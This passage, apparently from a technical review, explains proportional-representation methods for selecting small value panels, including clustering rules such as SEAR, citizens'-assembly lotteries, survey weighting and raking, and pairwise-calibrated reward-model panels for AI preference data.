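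Aziz and colleagues show that k-means, k-medoids and k-center can all violate PRF. Greedy Capture can too, because it removes everyone it captures, even when they outnumber the quota. Their alternative, the *Spatial Expanding Approval Rule* (SEAR), gives each person a budget of 1 and again grows circles around the candidates. When the people within a circle have n/k left between them, SEAR selects that circle's candidate and deducts exactly n/k in total from their budgets. Whatever remains can go towards another profile.

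On the line, the 40 people at 0 spend 33.3 of their 40 on a profile at their position, and the 40 people at 2 do the same. Each group has 6.7 left, and the people at 20 and 40 still have 20 in total. This is exactly enough for one more profile, but only if everyone contributes. The circle around 20 is the first to contain everyone, at radius 20. SEAR therefore chooses 0, 2 and 20, filling the place that Greedy Capture left free.

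SEAR always fills every place, because the budgets add up to n and each of the k profiles costs n/k. It also always satisfies PRF. Suppose a group fills ℓ quotas and has ℓ candidates within r of all its members, but fewer than ℓ panel members are within r of anyone in it. Up to radius r, its members would have paid only for profiles within r of themselves, and each purchase would have taken at most one quota from their budgets. They would therefore have had at least one quota left, and SEAR would have used it to buy another of their shared candidates, so this case cannot occur.

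This extra protection doesn't weaken the earlier guarantee. With a fixed candidate list, any panel that satisfies PRF is also (1 + √2)-proportional. When profiles may go anywhere, SEAR places them only at the positions of actual people and achieves a factor of 3.

### Every approval threshold at once

PRF closely resembles proportional justified representation (PJR), the rule for approval ballots that gives several places to a group filling several quotas. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, convert distances into approval ballots by supposing that everyone approves every candidate within a radius r. A panel satisfies *metric JR* if it satisfies justified representation for every r, and *metric PJR* if it satisfies PJR for every r. They show that metric PJR is equivalent to PRF with a fixed list of candidates.

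Metric JR removes the need to choose a threshold because it requires JR to hold at every threshold. The panel at 0, 20 and 40 fails metric JR because it satisfies JR with a threshold of 2 points but not with 1.

Greedy Capture always satisfies metric JR, and Kellerhals and Peters prove that metric JR alone is enough for the factor of 1 + √2. They also show that a developer can consider only the positions of real people as alternatives. If a panel satisfies metric JR for those alternatives, no quota-sized group can find any point in the space that is more than three times closer to all its members than the panel is. However, some populations have no panel that satisfies the metric version of a stronger voting guarantee, extended justified representation (EJR).

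Researchers have proposed many other definitions. *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation* (Kalayci and Kempe, 2026) sorts the main ones by whether they guarantee a large group one nearby profile or a number of nearby profiles proportional to the group's size. Within each family, several definitions are equivalent up to a constant factor.

The one-profile family includes proportional fairness and *individual fairness*. Individual fairness requires everyone to have a profile within the distance they would have to go to find a quota of people. A panel that satisfies either criterion with factor β also satisfies the other, with factor β + 1 or 2β depending on the direction. Neither guarantees much for people with unusual views. Someone at 40 on the line has to go 38 points to find a quota, so individual fairness allows their nearest profile to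 be 38 points away.

PRF and the *uniform core* both belong to the family of guarantees that give a large group a number of profiles proportional to its size. The uniform core ranks profiles by their distance from each person and limits how much a large group could gain at any rank by proposing its own share of the panel. A panel that satisfies PRF is in the uniform core with a factor of 5, and any panel in the uniform core with factor β satisfies PRF with factor β. The exact definition therefore matters less to a developer than whether large groups need one good profile or several.

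Definitions based on a group's *total* distance are an exception, because well-served members can offset neglected ones. Suppose 100 people form ten groups of ten, each at its own position and 1 unit from every other group. A panel of ten has two profiles at one group's position, none at another's, and one at each of the rest. The neglected group is large enough to fill a quota, and each member is 1 unit from the nearest profile but could be at distance zero. A test based only on the total distance of coalitions of 20 or more would miss this. Any such coalition includes at least ten people from outside the neglected group, and a new profile at that group's position would be 1 unit from each of them, so the coalition's total distance to it would be no lower than to the current panel.

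Kalayci and Kempe also analyse a version of SEAR that uses only each person's ranking of the candidates. Everyone first approves their top choice, then their top two, and so on, so the method never compares one person's distances with another's. Its guarantee is weaker, with a factor of about 5.71 for proportional fairness instead of 2.41. This version may still be the better choice when an embedding orders candidates well for each person but its distances aren't comparable between people.

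### Auditing a k-means panel

Many developers will keep using k-means because it is simple and fast, but they can still check whether its panel treats large groups fairly. Chen and colleagues give an exact method for finding the smallest ρ for which a panel is ρ-proportional. For each candidate y, the method divides each person's distance to the panel by their distance to y, then takes the largest value that a full quota of people reach or exceed. The maximum of these values over all candidates is ρ. With m candidates, the running time grows as (k + m)n. For a large population, a random sample of people gives nearly the same answer, and the sample size needed grows with the cube of k but doesn't depend on n.

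PRF is much harder to check. In *Check, Please*, He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) prove that no efficient method can check it for every panel unless P = NP. SEAR can always produce a panel that satisfies PRF, but a developer who gets a panel from elsewhere may be unable to tell whether that panel satisfies it.

*Metric PJR+* is a stricter guarantee but easier to check. It drops the condition that a group must have ℓ candidates in common. If a group fills ℓ quotas and all its members are within r of a single unchosen candidate, at least ℓ panel members must be within r of somebody in the group. SEAR satisfies this too. Checking is easier because each violation centres on one candidate, which leaves fewer possibilities to search. The general checking method is still too slow for large datasets, but He and colleagues give a faster one for small panels that goes through every subset of the panel.

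For larger panels, they propose a *default coalitions* test that checks only the most obvious complaints. For each unchosen candidate and each ℓ, it considers only the people closest to that candidate, taking just enough to fill ℓ quotas. Any panel that passes also satisfies metric PJR+ if the allowed distance from the group to its panel members is tripled, which again follows from the triangle inequality.

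| Guarantee | Does a suitable panel always exist? | Time to check a given panel |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | No | (k + m)n |
| PRF (metric PJR) | Yes | No efficient method unless P = NP |
| Metric PJR+ | Yes | mn log n × 2ᵏ for small panels |
| Default coalitions test | Yes | mn log n + mnk |

With 1,000 people who are also the candidates, checking metric PJR+ for a panel of five takes about 320 million steps, ignoring constant factors, which is easy for a computer. For a panel of 50, it takes about 10²² steps, which is infeasible, while the default coalitions test takes only about 60 million. A panel that fails the default coalitions test certainly violates metric PJR+, but neither passing nor failing shows whether it satisfies PRF.

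He and colleagues tried both tests on artificial data, with 20 to 100 points scattered around four, five or six centres on a plane. For each combination of settings, they drew 50,000 random panels of five. Depending on the settings, between 10.3% and 49.4% of the panels satisfied metric PJR+, and between 10.5% and 54.4% passed the default coalitions test, so the quick test caught most of the violations. Because k-means didn't produce these panels, the percentages don't show how often it fails. For k-means, He and colleagues give only a constructed example, much like the one with the three parks.

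Chen and colleagues audited k-means on real data, though none of it concerned values. K-means always produced a proportionally fair panel on measurements of 150 iris flowers, but sometimes failed to on the medical records of 768 people. They compared it with *Local Capture*, which starts from a random panel and repeatedly adds a candidate that a quota-sized group would prefer, removing the panel member who serves the fewest people. Local Capture may never stop making swaps, but on the medical records it always found a panel with ρ below 1.01.

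The third dataset contained 100,000 records of internet traffic, most of them from three large categories. The k-means panels had a ρ between 1,000 and 10,000 times that of the Local Capture panels. Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme outliers were responsible, which fits the way k-means places profiles in small, distant groups. An audit is probably most worthwhile for populations with a few very unusual respondents.

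### What proportionality costs

On the internet data, Local Capture's panels in turn had k-means totals that were worse by a similar factor. Chen and colleagues prove that this conflict can be arbitrarily bad. In the line example, requiring profiles at both 0 and 2 raised the best k-means total from 80 to 2,000. If the two small groups were ten times farther out, at 200 and 400, the k-means panel's profiles would move with them and its total would still be 80. The best proportionally fair panel would have a total of 200,000, because one profile would have to serve both small groups. Conversely, a panel with a k-means total close to the minimum can have an arbitrarily large ρ.

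One can minimize total distance among panels that are roughly proportional. Chen and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a panel whose total distance is at most eight times that of the best ρ-proportional panel, but which is only guaranteed to be (27(1 + ρ) + 1)-proportional. Even when an exactly proportional panel exists (ρ = 1), this guarantee is a factor of 55, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection.

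The results on real data are more encouraging. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (Cookson, Shah and Yu, 2026) studies people who may care about the other members of their cluster as well as its centre. In the experiments, the fair algorithms came close to perfect fairness. They were fairer than k-means and only slightly worse on the usual clustering objectives.

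When the conflict is severe, a developer may be able to avoid it by enlarging the panel. Chen and colleagues combined the k-means and Local Capture panels for the internet data, then removed as many profiles as they could while keeping ρ at most 20% above Local Capture's and the k-means total at most 50% above that of k-means. For panels of up to ten, they never needed more than three extra profiles. On the line, one extra profile is enough, since a panel at 0, 2, 20 and 40 matches everyone exactly.

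## Random sampling and survey weights

The simplest way to choose a panel is to draw k people at random from a population of n and use their value profiles. This doesn't require the distances used by clustering methods or the ballots used by voting rules, so the result doesn't depend on their quality. Everyone has the same chance of selection, k/n. Averaged over many draws, the panel's mean answer to any question equals the population's mean, even for questions nobody has thought to ask yet.

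But a developer normally uses just one draw. If a group makes up 10% of a large population, each pick misses it with probability 0.9, so a panel of k people includes nobody from the group with probability 0.9ᵏ. The last column of the table shows the typical gap between the panel's share of yes answers and the population's, measured as the standard deviation, √(0.25/k), for a question that splits the population evenly.

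| Panel size | Chance that a 10% group has no member | Typical error on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 29 points |
| 10 | 35% | 16 points |
| 30 | 4% | 9 points |
| 150 | under 0.01% | 4 points |

A panel needs 299 randomly drawn members to have a 95% chance of including someone from a 1% group. Very small panels can miss large groups too. If a developer draws three of the 100 people on the line at random, there is a 42% chance that the panel has nobody from position 0 or nobody from position 2, although each of those groups is large enough to fill a whole quota.

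### Strata and citizens' assemblies

*Stratified sampling* removes some of this luck. The developer divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws at random from each in proportion to its size. A panel of ten from the line, stratified by position, would always have four people at 0, four at 2, one at 20 and one at 40.

Developers rarely know people's values in advance, so they usually stratify by demographics. Ebadian and Micha (2024) point out in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that each added feature multiplies the number of strata. Two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 strata, too many for a panel of ten.

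Organisers of citizens' assemblies therefore set a minimum and a maximum number of places for each feature separately. They call these limits quotas, but "demographic targets" is a clearer name because the limits are unrelated to the quota n/k. A panel can meet every separate target and still miss combinations of features. Suppose half of a population are women, half are graduates, and the two features are unrelated. A panel of two female graduates and two male non-graduates meets both targets exactly but has no male graduates and no female non-graduates.

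*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers send thousands of invitations to randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2% to 5% volunteer. Graduates volunteer more often than others, so organisers need targets to correct the balance, and these targets make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten must be half graduates, each graduate has a 5/80 chance of a place (about 6%) and each non-graduate has a 5/20 chance (25%).

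An older procedure, which filled the places one at a time, gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' replacement, LEXIMIN, constructs a set of complete panels that all meet the targets and assigns each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In one assembly, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The least likely volunteer had a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN, compared with at most 0.03% under the old procedure. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one with lottery machines.

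Demographic targets do not necessarily make a panel's values more representative. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, drew panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents. They compared each panel's mix of climate concern with that of all the respondents by measuring the share of panel members who would have to be replaced for the two to match.

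| Selection method | Average mismatch in climate concern |
|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 9.4% |
| Targets for seven demographic features | 9.5% |
| Targets for demographics and party | 9.1% |
| Targets for demographics, party and climate concern | 3.5% |

Party support and climate concern were moderately correlated, yet adding party targets hardly improved the panel's match to the population on climate concern. A developer who wants a panel to match the population on a particular value should set a target for that value, which means asking every volunteer about it. Kalayci and colleagues also had respondents choose which of two hypothetical assembly members would represent them better. Differing from the respondent in party or climate concern counted against a member more than any demographic difference did.

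### A lottery that protects large groups

Ebadian and Micha combine equal chances with a guarantee for large groups, based on distances between people. Their method, *FairGreedyCapture*, grows circles around everyone at the same rate, as Greedy Capture does. The difference is that each person starts with a selection probability of k/n, and a circle opens when the unassigned probability inside it reaches 1. The method assigns exactly that much to the circle and later draws one person from it. With three places for the 100 people on the line, each person starts with 0.03:

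1. At radius 0, the 40 people at position 0 have a total of 1.2. A circle opens there, uses up 1 and leaves 0.2. The same happens at position 2.
2. The ten people at 20 have a total of 0.3, as do the ten at 40. Together with what is left at 0 and 2, this adds up to exactly 1, so the third circle must contain everyone. It opens around position 20 at radius 20.
3. The lottery draws one person from each circle. A theorem about matrices, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, ensures that it can do so without choosing anyone twice, while keeping everyone's overall chance at exactly 3%.

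Every possible panel now includes someone at 0 and someone at 2. The third place goes to a second person from position 0 or position 2 with probability 20% each, and to someone at 20 or 40 with probability 30% each. SEAR, the deterministic method that counts each place against the group that receives it, would always give this place to position 20. The lottery gives each person at 40 the same chance of being on the panel as everyone else.

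Ebadian and Micha measure how well a panel serves a person by the distance to that person's q-th closest panel member, so with q = 2 a person needs two members nearby. They prove that for every panel FairGreedyCapture can draw, and for every q, no alternative panel of m people could cut this distance by a factor of more than six for m quotas of the population. Greedy Capture guarantees a better factor, 2.41, but only for q = 1, where only the closest member matters, and it does not give people equal chances of selection.

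A uniform random draw guarantees no factor, because it can miss position 2 entirely when the 40 people there could have had a profile at distance zero. In experiments on two demographic datasets, Ebadian and Micha found that uniform draws did about as well as their method, FairGreedyCapture, when q was large. Uniform draws also did well when people were spread out, but often failed badly when people formed tight groups and q was small. FairGreedyCapture is therefore most useful for choosing a small panel from a population with distinct camps.

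No lottery with equal chances can guarantee a factor below 2. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) shows that a panel with factor 2 always exists if every person is a candidate. It is not yet known whether a lottery with equal chances can match this. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) extends the approach to a series of panels with no members in common, which would suit a developer who replaces the panel regularly.

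All of this assumes that one distance measure can describe how everyone judges similarity. Kalayci and colleagues tested this assumption on their respondents' choices between hypothetical assembly members. A distance with a single learned weight for each feature correctly predicted 69% to 76% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, depending on the task. A model with more than 200 coefficients, which let the importance of a feature vary with the respondent's characteristics, raised accuracy by only one to two percentage points. The main exception was that people who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred representatives as concerned as themselves, while fairly concerned people did not mind representatives who were more concerned. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this asymmetry.

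### Post-stratification and raking

Survey researchers often have to work with the people who responded, whoever they are. *Post-stratification* corrects the balance afterwards. It divides the population into cells that don't overlap and gives each respondent the weight

weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample.

Suppose 70 young and 30 old people answer a survey, and the population is evenly split between young and old. Each young respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each old respondent gets 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If 60% of the young respondents and 30% of the old ones say yes to a question, the unweighted result is 51% and the weighted result is 45%.

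Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 30 people. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 119, so the effective sample size is 10,000/119, or about 84. The weighted survey of 100 respondents is therefore about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 84.

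Post-stratification on several features requires the population share of every combination. Sometimes a developer knows only the totals for each feature, such as the share of young people and the share of graduates. *Raking* adjusts the weights to one set of totals at a time:

1. Scale the weights of young and old respondents so that the age shares are correct.
2. Scale the weights of graduates and non-graduates so that the education shares are correct. This disturbs the age shares.
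3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

Suppose the population is 50% young and 30% graduates, and the 100 respondents are as follows.

| Cell | Respondents | Weighted total after raking | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Young non-graduates | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Old graduates | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Old non-graduates | 20 | 40 | 2 |

The weighted sample is 46.3% young after one round and 49.8% young after two. The final weights match both totals and give an effective sample size of 77. However, raking uses no information about how age and education are related in the population. It preserves the strength of their association in the sample (the *odds ratio*), so the four age-by-education cells can be wrong even when the totals are correct.

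### Cells with one respondent or none

Neither method can correct for an empty cell, because it contains no answers to weight. A developer can merge the cell with a similar one, but this assumes that people in the two cells think alike. Adding features makes the problem worse. Wu and Bodhwani note that an estimate by age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than one by age and gender.

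A cell with one respondent can be almost as bad. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a poll by the University of Southern California (USC) and the Los Angeles Times generally showed Donald Trump ahead when most others showed Hillary Clinton ahead. The New York Times found that part of the reason was one respondent, a 19-year-old Black man from Illinois who supported Trump, as Miller (2016) reports in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*. He sometimes had 30 times the weight of the average respondent. Although about 3,000 people were on the panel, he could improve Trump's margin by one point. If the other 2,999 had equal weights, his weight would have cut the effective sample size to about 2,340.

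The Los Angeles Times replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016) that the 19-year-old's effect was often less than a point. It also pointed to another young Black man with a large weight who supported Clinton. The weights were large because the pollsters chose to balance small groups as well as large ones. They could have *trimmed* the weights by capping them, but young Black people would then have counted for too little.

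Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, argues that pollsters don't have to choose between these two problems. "Mister P" is a nickname for *multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP), which works in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts the answer to one question from features such as sex, ethnicity, age and education.
2. Use the model to estimate the average answer in every cell, including empty ones.
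3. Average these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

The multilevel part is that cells with few respondents borrow information from similar cells. In a simplified version, the estimate for a cell with n respondents is

(n × cell's average answer + m × prediction from similar cells) / (n + m),

where m is larger when similar cells tend to agree closely. Suppose m is 9 and similar cells suggest that 10% of a group support a candidate. If the cell's only respondent is a supporter, the estimate is (1 + 0.9)/10, or 19%, where ordinary weighting would put it at 100%. With 100 respondents, half of them supporters, the estimate would be 47%, close to what they actually said.

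MRP has two drawbacks for choosing a panel: it estimates answers rather than weights for people, and it needs a separate model for each question. It is probably more useful for estimating the population's answer shares, which a developer can then use as targets when fitting a weighted panel.

### Selection within cells

A larger problem is that the people who respond may differ from others in the same cell. Suppose the survey in which 60% of young and 30% of old respondents said yes ran online, half of all old people are never online, and 70% of those offline would say yes. The true share is then 50% among old people and 55% in the population. The weighted result of 45% is ten points too low, while the unweighted result of 51% was four points too low. Weighting increased the error because it gave more influence to the old respondents, who were not representative of old people as a whole.

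Errors of this kind are usually invisible, but official records of how many people had received a COVID-19 vaccine dose provided a rare check. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three weighted surveys with those records.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
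| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, which explains part of its error. The Household Pulse weighted by both but was almost as far off. Axios-Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access and tablets to people who lacked them. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's weighting. The reweighted wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. They conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

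They also explain why size didn't help. For an unweighted survey of n people from a population of N,

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. In a true random sample, ρ is close to zero. With 250,000 responses from 255 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. The ordinary effective sample size gives no warning of this, because it measures only the precision lost to unequal weights.

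Studies in other countries found similar problems. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37 points for a large weighted survey in India and 14 points for one about a tenth of its size. There is no official record of people's values to check against, so a developer whose raters are unrepresentative in this way may never find out.

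### Weights on the k-means panel

The k-means panel at 1, 20 and 40 has the correct average of 6.8 when its profiles are weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. These are post-stratification weights, with the clusters as cells. They still do not reproduce the split between 0 and 2. In the population, 60% of people want the assistant to show at least some caution with medical questions, but all three profiles on the panel do, so the weighted share is 100% whatever the weights.

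The lottery might draw a panel at 0, 2 and 20, which has the opposite problem. If the profile at 20 also represents the people at 40, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The share who want some caution is then correct at 60%, but the average falls to 4.8. Weights only adjust how much each profile counts, so they can't add the missing position at 40.

### How AI preference data are sampled

Preference datasets for AI training have many of the same weaknesses as online surveys. PRISM, released in 2024, was an early attempt to collect ratings of chatbot responses from a wide range of people and record who they were. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but more than 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

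Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct this imbalance with the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. They used LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145 from PRISM's 1,394 raters, with targets for seven demographic features of US adults, and trained a language model only on the panel's preferences. They trained another model on all raters' preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers best followed the 75-clause version of the constitution from the US public consultation on Polis. The panel model beat a model trained on all raters without weights in 62% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat that unweighted model in only 52%.

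This gap is surprising because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average of the panel objectives over all possible draws, so the two methods represent the same mix of people on average. Training on the small panel changed the model more, but the ranking stayed the same when the team shortened the training to compensate. They trained on only one panel, so it may have been a lucky draw. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US group of raters, and a British rater who matches the target population in age, education and religion may still have British values.

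PLURAL starts from a much better sample, drawn from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They stratified by sex, age and education, and used the survey's weights to set the target for each stratum. To choose the sample size, they simulated 10,000 draws at each candidate size and required that in 99% of draws, less than 5% of the sample would have to move to another stratum to match the target. Every country needed between 50 and 100 respondents.

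These are panels of real people, but the test covers only demographics. On a value that divides a country evenly, a simple random sample of 100 would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and stratification reduces this error only as far as sex, age and education predict the value. Language models then turned the respondents' survey answers into about 500,000 synthetic examples of preferred and rejected chatbot responses for training. Models trained on these examples moved closer to their target countries' cultural profiles, but the differences between the models were only about 18% as large as those between the countries. So a well-drawn sample doesn't guarantee that the trained models will reflect its diversity.

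*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences collected directly from people. Agarwal and colleagues report that it has 3,500 annotators in five countries, three of them non-Western. Compared with PLURAL, it has more annotators per country and includes real judgments of chatbot responses, but it covers far fewer countries.

HUMAINE, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by human preference, also weights its results to match census figures. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), it recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and stratified them by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Some groups still provide little data. For a comparison of 15 models, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists ethnic groups with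 between 1,392 and 14,266 votes. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smallest of these groups cast about 13 votes per pair. Weighting can't correct for any differences between people who join Prolific and others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

Population weights can make predictions worse when a language model simulates the groups. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models generate several perspectives for each demographic group and combined them to predict a population's opinions. Equal weights gave better predictions overall than weights based on group size. The simulations were less accurate for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the less accurate simulations.

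## Fitting a small weighted panel to known answer shares

With weights based on population shares, each panel on the line matched either the average of 6.8 or the 60% of people who want some caution, but not both. A developer who chooses the positions and weights together can match both figures. Profiles at 0, 2 and 30 with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 match them exactly. Profiles at 0, 10 and 18 with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 also match them exactly, although nobody in the population is at 10 or 18.

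Fitting methods match a small weighted panel to known answer shares, such as the published totals of a survey, on many questions at once. Unlike post-stratification, they match answers instead of demographics. They also don't need a record of who gave which answer, unlike methods that sort annotators into hidden groups.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues fit panels of reward functions. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, let p(x, A, B) be the share of annotators who prefer A. The panel's own share is the total weight of the reward functions that score A higher:

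p̂(x, A, B) = Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B)],

where the last term is 1 if rⱼ scores A above B and 0 otherwise. A panel is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if (p̂ − p)², averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and the functions that score A higher have weights of 0.4 and 0.25. The panel's share is then 65%, and this pair adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the average. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The pairs come from an existing chatbot's responses, so a disagreement over responses that this chatbot rarely produces has little effect on ε.

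A panel doesn't need many functions to be well calibrated. Halpern and colleagues prove this by drawing k annotators at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A in a given pair, the expected squared gap between p and the panel's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). The expected average over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k), and at least one draw must do as well as that. So 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared gap at or below ε. A root-mean-square gap of 10 percentage points needs at most 25 functions, and a gap of 5 points needs at most 100, however large the population is.

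The same arithmetic gives the error of a random sample, so a random panel of 25 people would do about as well. Its profiles would also belong to real people. But since developers never see those people's complete reward functions, they have to construct the panel's functions.

### Why an exact fit is hard to find

Suppose there is only one prompt, with m possible responses, and the developer knows the exact share for every pair of responses. Then there is always a perfectly calibrated panel with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions, or 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find a perfectly calibrated panel in every case unless P = NP.

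Finding a panel that matches the shares exactly is hard because the shares constrain one another. For example, no population could have 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. With more responses, there are many more such constraints. A fast method for finding perfect panels would also give a fast test of whether a table of shares is possible. That test could be used to solve a problem known to be NP-hard: given a list of demands that one item come before another, find the order that breaks the fewest.

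### Training one reward model at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues settle for an approximate fit and build the panel in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares themselves, where developers usually keep only the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the panel's current share from the annotators' share. Call the difference e.
3. Train another reward model r to minimise the average of (e − σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))², where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. (The e in σ is the usual mathematical constant.)
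4. Add this model to the panel, recompute all the weights to minimise the squared error, and return to step 2.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and the first model also picks A. The panel's share for A is then 100%, which is 30 points too high, so training pushes the second model towards B. If the second model then picks B, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fit this pair exactly. Each new model therefore corrects the errors of the earlier ones and need not resemble a person.

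The team trained panels of eight models, each starting from a version of Llama-3-8B, on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators | Average votes per pair | Average share choosing the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
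| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

The best possible single reward function always sides with the majority. On prompts held back from training, a panel of two to four models was enough to beat it on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

A panel can win this comparison without carrying any information about the population. Let q be the share of annotators who choose the majority's answer. A single function that always matches the majority has a squared error of (1 − q)². A panel of two equally weighted functions that always give opposite answers predicts a 50% share every time, so its squared error is (q − 0.5)². The second error minus the first is q − 0.75, so the uninformative panel has the lower average error whenever q averages less than 75%. If the held-back prompts resemble the rest, it would beat the best single function on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.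 The result on Reddit TL;DR is the most convincing, because q averages 84% there and the annotators are people, but that is also the smallest dataset.

The measured errors also include noise from having so few votes. With four annotators and an evenly split population, even a perfect panel would have an expected squared error of 0.25/4, or about 0.06. This noise adds the same expected amount to every panel's error, so a developer can still choose between panels by their measured errors.

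The models within each panel ranked responses differently, though less so on Reddit TL;DR than elsewhere. However, they may not represent different values. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models of one panel all favoured cautious, neutral answers that differed mainly in tone, focus and length.

### Different populations with the same shares

Suppose the residents of two towns, each with 100 people, compare chatbot responses to two prompts. One prompt asks for feedback on an essay, and the responses are blunt or gentle. The other asks a medical question, and the responses are short or detailed.

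| People who prefer | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt feedback and short answers | 50 | 0 |
| Blunt feedback and detailed answers | 0 | 50 |
| Gentle feedback and short answers | 0 | 50 |
| Gentle feedback and detailed answers | 50 | 0 |

In both towns, half the people prefer blunt feedback and half prefer short answers. An equally weighted panel of one "blunt and short" profile and one "gentle and detailed" profile matches these shares exactly in both towns. The profiles describe everyone in Town 1, but each resident of Town 2 disagrees with each profile about one of the two prompts.

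Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any panel that reproduces the shares. Such a panel is good enough if the system draws a profile at random for each request, because the mix of answers is then correct in both towns. But if the system assigns each user the profile that fits best, it serves Town 2 poorly on half of its prompts.

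The problem remains even with a single prompt. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, and nobody puts B first. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison still splits 50–50, but half the people put B first. Halpern and colleagues note that recovering people's first choices would require richer questions, such as ones that ask people to rank several responses.

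Even one evenly split pair is ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list three explanations for a 50–50 split: two firm camps, a population in which everyone wavers, or people who have no preference but had to choose. They prove that anonymous forced choices cannot tell these apart. Asking the same people twice would reveal the firm disagreement, which they measure as

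τ = 2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person contradicts themselves).

If half the people always give one answer and the other half always give the opposite, different people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 1. If everyone wavers evenly between the two answers, people contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, and τ is 0. Letting people decline to choose would show how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and their formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Real annotators may remember their first answer, which would make their disagreement look firmer than it is.

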